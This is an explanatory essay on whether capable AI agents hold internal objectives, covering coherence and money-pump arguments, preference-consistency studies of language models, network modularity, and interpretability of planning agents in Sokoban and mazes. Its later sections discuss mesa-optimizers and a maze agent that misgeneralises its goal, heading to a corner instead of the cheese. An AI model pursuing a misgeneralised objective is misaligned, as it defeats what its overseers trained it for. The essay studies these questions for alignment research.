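The theorems about world models do not establish whether a capable agent has an objective of its own. Another argument for such an objective starts from consistency. An agent whose choices conflict will waste resources, so pressure to avoid waste should favour coherence. An agent is coherent if all its choices can be described as maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

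### A circle of paid trades

Suppose an agent owns a hat and $30. It prefers a scarf to the hat, gloves to the scarf, and the hat to the gloves, and it will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader takes the hat and $1 for a scarf, then the scarf and $1 for gloves, then the gloves and $1 for the original hat. The agent now has its hat back, but only $27. Ten rounds of this trading, which philosophers call a money pump, would leave it with the hat and no money.

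No utility function U over the three items can describe this agent. Such a function would need U(scarf) > U(hat), U(gloves) > U(scarf) and U(hat) > U(gloves), which together imply that U(hat) is greater than itself.

If the agent's reward depended on how much money it had left, training would tend to weaken at least one of the three preferences and so break the circle. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that such arguments give a reason to expect goal-directed AI. She calls an AI goal-directed if it consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

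### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The standard result about such agents comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked on it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
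- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p<sub>i</sub>U(o<sub>i</sub>), where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of outcome o<sub>i</sub>.

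We can find U by offering an agent choices. Suppose a second agent prefers the hat to the scarf and the scarf to the gloves. We set U(hat) = 1 and U(gloves) = 0, then offer it a choice between the scarf and a lottery that gives the hat with probability p and the gloves otherwise. If it is indifferent when p = 0.7, then U(scarf) = 0.7. The theorem implies that it will choose the scarf over a coin flip between the hat and the gloves, which has an expected utility of only 0.5. But we calculated 0.7 from the agent's choices, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent stores that number.

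### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

In 2018, Rohin Shah objected that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* constructs such a function by assigning a higher utility to the history the agent actually produces than to any other history. Under this function, the first agent maximises its utility by paying $30 to go round the circle ten times.

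*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the theorem and goals. One way to connect them is to let utility depend only on final outcomes. Ending up with a hat and no money is worse than ending up with the same hat and $30, so trading in a circle until the money is gone can't be the best choice. Training often rewards end results, and it would rarely reward a preference for circular trades.

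This is a good reply if the question is how capable agents will behave. However, its premise that outcomes are what matter comes from facts about training, not from the theorem. An agent can also behave coherently about outcomes without an internal objective, as the table agent on the seven-by-seven grid shows.

### Avoiding losses without a single ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that agents must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley found that none of the cited theorems has this conclusion. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies, and the complete class theorem, which is, assumes that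 the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments connect violations of the axioms to losses, but they rely on further assumptions. A 2022 book by Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, and the pumps for the three axioms other than completeness all assume completeness. Thornley therefore concentrates on completeness.

Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. A trader might then persuade them to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and later the album for the egg alone, leaving them a dollar poorer.

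They can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and a dollar for the album, they would keep the album rather than trade it for the egg alone. Thornley shows that this policy never forces them to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades on offer. The policy doesn't help the agent with the hat. After swapping the hat for the scarf, it would have to refuse the gloves because it prefers the hat, even though it prefers the gloves to the scarf.

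A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and had to consider other ways of showing that agents with incomplete preferences lose out. Training might well favour complete preferences for some other reason. But Thornley's policy shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without ranking all outcomes on one scale.

Shards could produce an agent like this. Suppose one shard scores clothes for warmth and another scores them for looks, and the agent makes a swap only if one score rises and neither falls. No series of swaps can return it to clothes it has already traded away, so pressure to avoid being pumped would leave both shards in place. But the agent has no exchange rate between warmth and looks, so no single utility function describes it.

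### One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

Even if an agent's choices are complete and consistent, they don't reveal which objective produced them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner p as a function that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Suppose we offer an agent a hat or a scarf, and it always takes the hat. At least two pairs fit:

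- R(hat) = 1, R(scarf) = 0, and p takes the option with the highest reward.
- R(hat) = −1, R(scarf) = 0, and p takes the option with the lowest reward.

The first agent prefers the hat and chooses what it prefers, while the second prefers the scarf but always chooses wrongly. It is also possible that the reward function R is zero for everything and the planner p takes the hat whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Observing the agent in more situations doesn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that we know its whole policy.

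Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve this problem. Any pair that produces π has to contain about as much information as π does, and we can write down all three of these pairs by adding very little to π, so they are close to the simplest possible. A pair that matches our ordinary judgments about what a person wants, and which mistakes they make, will usually be more complicated, they argue. This part of their case is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language. They conclude that we need assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply.

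They were writing about machines that try to learn human preferences by watching people, but researchers can also edit a network. Suppose the network does store R, and someone changes it to R(hat) = 0 and R(scarf) = 1. The first agent switches to the scarf, and the other two still take the hat. A second edit that makes the hat more rewarding than the scarf would distinguish those two, because the agent with the perverse planner would switch to the scarf and the last agent would still take the hat.

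The grid's table agent also fits this scheme if the reward is 1 for the move listed for each square and the planner picks the move with the highest reward. But describing the table's entries as a reward function doesn't make the agent retargetable.

### Do larger language models have more consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models made coherent choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed the models two outcomes at a time and asked them to choose one by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers.

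They then fitted utilities with a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ<sup>2</sup>(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ<sup>2</sup>(x) + σ<sup>2</sup>(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time.

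In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones, and the larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

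Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems. Probes could recover the utilities from the models' activations, but the models may not use these utilities. The researchers also trained a model to adopt the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. This shows that preferences can change together, but it doesn't locate a part of the network that holds them, because training can adjust weights anywhere.

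Later work supports the trend in cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and made them start on the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of Quora-style questions. Excluding models that strongly favoured the option in a certain position weakened the trend. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles, with transitivity scores from 0.957 for an 8-billion-parameter model to 1 for several larger ones.

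But a consistent ranking need not have much effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities again and tested whether the preferred outcomes worked as incentives. Wang and colleagues report that these outcomes had no reliable effect on the models' performance. An objective has to determine what a system steers towards, so forced choices may measure a ranking that isn't an objective. However, the models may already have been performing as well as they could, in which case no incentive could have helped.

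### Stricter tests of coherence

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement, so the win rate should never fall as the versions become more desirable.

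Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences passed, even though the models ordered the versions correctly 97% of the time in direct comparisons. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Without reasoning, the nano, mini and standard versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. Reasoning before answering raised these scores to 58%, 74% and 59%.

The test is strict, because one extra loss in 20 comparisons can make a sequence fail. The win rates of the lowest-scoring model, at 10%, fitted a steadily rising curve better than those of almost any other model. So the results are stronger evidence of local inconsistencies than of a lack of preferences. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

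Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked at the pattern of the inconsistencies. Suppose a model follows the ranking A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Seven open models compared 50 items in each of four domains, including jokes and moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. If the choices come from a single ranking plus random noise, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever happens more often. The models violated this condition more than random noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted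 new choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Shard theory could explain this by assigning each ranking to a different shard, but competing motives may not be needed to produce the pattern. More than one ranking was also needed to explain several models' answers about which of two cities has more people, and those answers presumably reflect patchy knowledge. Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave as if they had several rankings, without claiming that separate mechanisms produce them.

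Their results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, its majority choices form no cycle. These percentages still violate the condition, which requires the model to choose A over C at least 90% of the time.

### Whether the trends conflict

Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, which seems to point the other way. Their work develops an idea from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who observed that people who fear misaligned superintelligence tend to assume it will be "supercoherent", whereas humans are intelligent and often a "hot mess".

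Harder questions usually take longer to answer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up more of their error. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced variance's share of the error in most cases, and averaging many answers reduced it much more.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers got closer to that point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. From this, they infer that the transformers learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The objective was the same throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether it could be replaced without damaging the rest of the skill.

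*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, points out that variance can make up a large share of the error even when the error is tiny. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a large model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. Variance's share rises from 25% to 75%, although the large model's answers vary less and its total error is a tenth as large. The post also notes that in the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with model size on four of five groups of questions. In a reply, one of the paper's researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

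Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's choices between different outcomes, usually from one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts at a single task with a right answer. A model could therefore rank every outcome consistently and still fail long coding tasks in a different way each time. Mazeika and colleagues disagree more directly with Ajayi and colleagues, because both groups studied preferences between outcomes. The evidence suggests that larger models have fewer outright preference cycles, but not that every kind of inconsistency disappears with scale.

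None of these measurements can show whether a consistent model has an internal objective, because the table agent would pass all of them on its grid.

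## Do varied tasks and wiring costs make networks modular?

A network's choices alone can't reveal how it works inside, but researchers can also examine its connections. Biologists had reasons to study modularity before AI researchers did, because animals have separate hearts and livers and different parts of their brains do different jobs, whereas early neural networks that evolved in computer simulations usually weren't divided into distinct parts. Two of the main explanations for modularity in living things are that they face changing goals with shared subproblems, and that connections use resources. If similar pressures act on AI systems in training, they might separate a system's goal from its knowledge.

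### Measuring structural modularity

Q, the score that Béna and Goodman used, is the share of a network's connections that lie inside groups minus the share that chance would put there. For a network with m connections,

Q = Σ<sub>c</sub> [L<sub>c</sub>/m − (K<sub>c</sub>/2m)<sup>2</sup>],

where L<sub>c</sub> is the number of connections inside group c and K<sub>c</sub> is the number of connection ends at its nodes. Each connection has two ends, so there are 2m ends in total. If we paired them at random, both ends of a connection would land in group c with a probability of about (K<sub>c</sub>/2m)<sup>2</sup>.

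Suppose nodes A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one connection joins C to D. The network then has seven connections with 14 ends, seven in each triangle. Six of the seven connections, or 86%, lie inside a triangle. If the ends were paired at random, we would expect (7/14)<sup>2</sup> + (7/14)<sup>2</sup> = 50%, so Q = 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. If we instead grouped A and B with D, and C with E and F, only two connections would lie inside groups, and Q would be 0.29 − 0.50 = −0.21. Because Q depends on the grouping, programs search for the grouping with the highest Q.

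A positive modularity score doesn't prove that a network has modules. A ring of six nodes scores 0.17 when cut in half, so a score means little without a comparison. The result can also depend on the measure. Daniel Filan and colleagues reported in 2020 that ordinary trained networks contained clusters, but when they repeated the analysis with a different measure, they reportedly found no more modularity than chance would produce.

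### Changing goals and costly connections

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on a "retina" of eight pixels. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selects the best networks in a population and copies them with random changes. When the goal was always to report whether there were objects on both the left and the right, the networks that evolved were not modular. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed a module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, so only the final part had to change when the goal did.

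This treatment is called modularly varying goals, because the goals change but keep the same subproblems. It could favour modular networks because they can adapt more easily. If the final part of a modular network contains a tenth of the weights, evolution has to search only that tenth after the goal changes, whereas a non-modular network might need changes almost everywhere.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that a cost on connections was enough to make networks modular. They used the same retina, kept the goal fixed at "left and right", and ran evolution for 25,000 generations. In half of their 100 runs, selection favoured short connections as well as right answers. Q reached 0.42 with this connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the others.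 When the goal then changed to "left or right", networks that had evolved with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each level of modularity and cost. They found non-modular networks that solved the task perfectly, so selecting only for right answers did little to favor modules. The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separable parts, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Wiring costs can therefore produce clusters that don't correspond to separate subproblems.

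The effect of changing goals has been harder to reproduce. In 2022, a team that included Lucius Bushnaq and was mentored by Wentworth tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment with neural networks. They also used an evolutionary algorithm, but with a simpler way of selecting parents. Their networks became non-modular whether or not the goal varied, and changing the mutation rate or population size didn't make them modular. The team suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favour a non-modular network that handles that particular switch well. If so, modules would help mainly with new goals, and experiments should use a new goal each time.

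A separate experiment tested a version of this idea with ordinary neural-network training. The network received images of two digits, x and y. It always had to output x + y in some runs and ax + by in others, where a and b changed every ten passes through the data and the network received no information about them. A modular network's activations should change less when only one digit changes, because the module for the other digit is unaffected. The average change was 0.68 times the size of the activations with the fixed goal and 0.55 times with varied goals. This is a modest effect, based on about four runs of each kind and a rough measure.

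### Why gradient descent often produces tangles

A task with completely separate parts doesn't guarantee a modular network. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with four inputs and four outputs. Each output depended on just one input, so four unconnected subnetworks could have solved the task. But ordinary gradient descent produced networks that mixed the inputs in their early layers and separated them later. There are many more ways to mix and then separate the inputs than to keep them apart throughout.

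Adding noise of a constant size to the activations didn't help. Qian and colleagues show that in a simple network such noise has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of squared weights. That sum doesn't change when the network mixes its channels by a rotation. For example, a unit that reads only the first of two channels might have weights of 1 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, both weights are 0.71. Their squares still add up to 1, but the sum of their absolute sizes rises from 1 to 1.41. A penalty on absolute sizes, called an L1 penalty, therefore favours the unmixed version.

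Noise that grew with each unit's activation did produce four separate clusters. But the number of training examples this required grew exponentially with the number of separate parts, and too much noise made the networks less accurate.

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested L1 penalties on networks that calculated a + b, ab, a<sup>2</sup>, b<sup>2</sup> and a(a + b) from the same inputs. They measured how strongly the important weights in each layer specialised in one calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, this score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer remained largely shared. A penalty on squared weights had much less effect. The researchers also connected the specialised parts in a new way to calculate a(a + b) without retraining, so at least some of these parts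 were reusable.

Ordinary weight decay penalises squared weights too, so it provides little of this pressure. Forcing weights into clusters isn't a good substitute. Rossigneux (2026) reports in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that doing so reduces accuracy and that the clusters don't take on meaningful roles, which fits Béna and Goodman's results on wiring and function.

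### Specialised parts with little reuse

A reusable planner would need specialised parts, and the network would have to use the same part for many problems. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for both specialisation and reuse. They froze a trained network's weights, then trained a mask to delete as many of them as possible while the network could still do one chosen task. They treated the remaining weights as the module for that task.

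Networks that learned to add and multiply used partly different weights for the two operations, especially in the middle layers. But networks that had to calculate a + b and c + d learned addition separately for each sum. Deleting the weights that a simple feedforward network used for a + b reduced its accuracy on that sum to 20%, but its accuracy on c + d was still 94%. In a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each step, the figures were 2% and 100%.

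Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. This is a problem for Wentworth's argument that recursion favours one planner for all subproblems. If subproblems arise in different parts of a network, gradient descent might build a separate planner for each part, just as it built two adders. The problem is smaller if every goal arrives through the same input. The networks were also small and had no penalty for learning the same operation twice.

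Recurrent networks trained on many tasks show more reuse. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained such networks on simple cognitive tasks, such as pointing away from a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In some networks, groups of units specialised in particular tasks. This depended on the activation function, the formula that turns a unit's total input into its output. The groups appeared with softplus, whose outputs are always positive, but not with tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

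Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that these networks reuse patterns of activity across tasks. For example, a network can use the same ring of stable states for several tasks that require it to remember a direction. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes a version with 15 tasks, in which a separate input specifies the task, so these networks resemble a goal-conditioned policy. All the tasks share the same sensory inputs and outputs, which probably encourages reuse, given what Csordás and colleagues found.

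The tanh networks were more modular than they looked. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) compared the pointing task with the choosing task and looked for double dissociations, where deleting one part of a network harms only the first task and deleting another harms only the second. When the researchers deleted individual units, softplus networks scored 0.59 on an index of this effect and tanh networks scored 0.00. But the tanh networks scored 0.37 when the researchers learned a rotation of the activations and deleted directions instead of units, and 0.47 when they used a more flexible transformation. The two tasks were partly separable, although no group of units was responsible for either. The grid agent that stores p + g and p − g is separable in the same way, so a search for clusters of units could miss a separable goal.

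### Modules in large language models

Current language models have specialised neurons even though nobody designed them that way. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the answer. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

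They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from a version of the problem that had a different answer. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for tasks in other domains. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, had a division between language and everything else but not between the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that specialisation develops along with competence, though GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways. The result is stronger than Nayebi's informational modularity, which doesn't specify which neurons hold the information. But the result concerns what the neurons do and doesn't show that connections between the domains are sparse.

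Designers build some modules into mixture-of-experts models. Many layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. If experts specialised by subject, a user who needed only mathematics could delete most of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tried deleting experts from a standard model with 128. Keeping only the most relevant quarter for each subject reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth reduced it by about 15. The experts had mostly specialised in surface patterns such as prepositions and punctuation.

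Wang and colleagues then trained a model in which all the words in a document had to use the same limited pool of experts. Its experts specialised by subject, the losses fell to about 1 and 3 points, and the full model performed about as well as the standard one. A small change to training can therefore greatly affect what the modules specialise in.

Standard models also specialise by subject, but this shows up in individual neurons rather than whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six models by how much they contributed to text from different domains. The top neurons for two samples of text from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74%, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different domains. These neurons were spread over experts that each served several domains. If such a model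 had a goal module, it might therefore not be one of the experts.

Wiring constraints can also make transformers easier to separate into parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on models whose training forced most of their weights to be zero. The smallest circuits that could do certain simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), many of the nonzero weights have an identifiable role, whereas a weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. Most large language models are trained without this constraint.

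### From modules to goals

The modules in these experiments correspond to sides of a retina, arithmetic operations, subjects or kinds of reasoning. A module for physical reasoning contains knowledge of the world and ways of using it, and could be used for almost any objective. Finding such modules is therefore not evidence that the network stores its objective separately.

Penalising connections can make a network modular without isolating its goal. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach one of two keys on a four-by-four grid. They penalised connections, with a larger penalty for longer ones. The networks divided into one module for moving left and right and another for moving up and down. Both modules used the input that identified the target key, however strong the penalty was, which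 makes sense because the best step in either direction depends on which key the agent has to reach. An experimenter could change the target through the input, but the network had no goal module. With only two targets and 32 units in each hidden layer, though, such a module may have been of little use.

Kashtan and Alon's explanation suggests that modules form around things that vary separately. To separate knowledge from objectives, training would have to vary the world and the objective independently. On the seven-by-seven grid, this means moving the walls and the mark independently. If each arrangement of walls always came with the mark in the same place, the agent could learn a route for each arrangement and ignore the mark. The objectives should also share subproblems and be too numerous for the agent to learn a separate response to each.

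This pressure is weaker if the network receives the current goal as an input, as a goal-conditioned policy does. Kashtan and Alon's networks didn't receive the goal and had to change their connections each time it changed, so it helped if only a small part of the network needed to change.

*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, 2024) describes another way to handle such switches. The network had gates that turned groups of weights up or down, and gradient descent adjusted the gates faster than the weights. As the tasks alternated, the weights formed modules for different tasks, and the gates came to represent the current task. The gates resemble an internal goal variable, but the designer provided them, and they selected among task modules instead of giving new targets to a single planner.

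Ordinary language-model training provides only some of the variation that would favour a separate objective. In pretraining, the model predicts text by people who want different things in the same world. The seller and the buyer of a used car may describe it differently, so a model can predict both better if it tracks the car's condition separately from what each writer wants. But the writer's aim is then one more fact in the world model, and the model itself is always trained to predict accurately.

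Later training varies the instructions, but they arrive in the prompt. A standing objective that earns high reward under every instruction never has to change, so this training puts little pressure on the network to keep such an objective in a separate part.

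## What has been found inside networks that learned to plan

Most of the networks in the modularity experiments had nothing to plan. Other researchers have looked inside agents that must act over many steps, and in four cases we can ask the same three questions. We can ask whether the agent has a world model and a planner, whether someone can change its target (the particular place or thing it is heading for), and whether someone can change its objective (whatever makes it head for that sort of target). On the seven-by-seven grid, an agent that goes to column 2 instead of column 6 has a new target, while one that starts avoiding marked squares has a new objective.

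### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies are recurrent networks with three layers, which run three times before every move. Much of their internal activity takes the form of grids that line up with the board. The designers gave the agents no world model and no search procedure. The agents learned by trial and error, gaining 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and losing 0.1 for every step.

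Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the picture of the board, which helps rule out the possibility that the probes were computing good routes themselves. Together, the predictions traced paths from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it began. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such an agent often paces without being made to wait, which gives it time to refine its plan.

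To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark squares on the short route as "never step here" and the start of the long route as "go this way". The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when the edits used random vectors. Edits to make it push a box along the longer route worked in 56 to 81% of attempts. The successful edits changed the agent's route but not its destination, since an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also solved the level.

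*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of this design builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of its path and a "right" channel at the next two.

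A plan starts as short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets. Small sets of weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen these pieces one square at a time. If the "right" channel is active at column 3, one kernel activates it at column 4, which extends a path forward from a box. Another kernel activates it at column 2, which extends a path backward from a target. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a path usually goes straight until something blocks it. The kernels amount to part of a world model, because they encode the fact that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right.

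When a path runs into a wall, the kernels carry the wall's negative activations back along the path and erase its last squares, so a different path can form. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values positive. In the channels for long-term plans, this stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring square in 85% of cases. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. If a box still has two possible paths, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the network chooses the direction with the higher activation.

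The researchers also erased what the channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain most of the difference.

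So the agent has a planner and at least part of a world model. The planner is also reusable, since the same kernels work for every box, every target and every arrangement of walls. This is partly because the designers chose an architecture that applies the same weights at every square. The feedforward networks that learned addition twice had no such weight sharing. The agent had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, including the outer walls, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the planner's kernels by 1.4.

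### Why the Sokoban planner has no clean goal module

Taufeeque and colleagues call their agent a mesa-optimizer and conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both search and an explicit objective. The agent clearly searches, but its explicit objective is harder to locate.

Taufeeque and colleagues point to the path channels themselves, where positive activations spread from the targets and negative ones from obstacles. The agent follows the path with the higher activation, so the activations behave like a value function, but they are also the plan. Raising the activations along a path both raises the value assigned to that path and moves the plan toward it. There is no separate score that someone could change and leave the plan to adjust in response.

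The agent's preference for short paths shows how far the objective has merged with the planner. The path channels don't give longer paths lower activations, even though each step cost 0.1 points in training. The agent usually takes the shorter path because paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with all but the last two squares of each path filled in, the agent chose the longer route, which reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter.

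To make this agent take scenic routes, someone would have to change the kernels that build every plan, because the network has no number representing the penalty for a step that they could change instead. Changing the kernels could easily stop the agent from finding any route.

The target is much easier to change. If a target square is moved in the picture, the agent will push boxes to the new place. But its tendency to push boxes onto target squares comes from the weights that start paths there and the signals that stop paths when they arrive. Every training level had the same objective, so training never rewarded the network for keeping that objective replaceable. This fits Rohin Shah's expectation that a planner trained for one final goal would become tied to it, but it is only weak evidence about planners trained for many goals.

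### A maze network with two goals

In the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, researchers found an editable representation of the target. But the network also had a second goal, which was to reach the top-right corner. In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five area at that corner. When the cheese was outside that area, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes moved past it towards the corner, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

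Mini and colleagues studied the agent's choice between cheese and corner in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two split at a fork. They could predict the choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, including the distance between the fork and the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner that considered only the number of steps would ignore straight-line distance. The pattern looks more like what shard theory predicts, with a motive growing stronger when its object is nearby.

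About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. A new position for the cheese often requires the same move at the fork, so the 40% is not a success rate. The 11% suggests that these channels also carry some other information.

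The single edit that sent the agent somewhere new was in one of these channels. Mini and colleagues measured its effect by calculating the typical probability of each correct step on the direct route to the place they had chosen. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this probability averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it could still reach the place after a wrong move. So the target is causally separable to a degree, but these edits give only partial control over where the agent goes.

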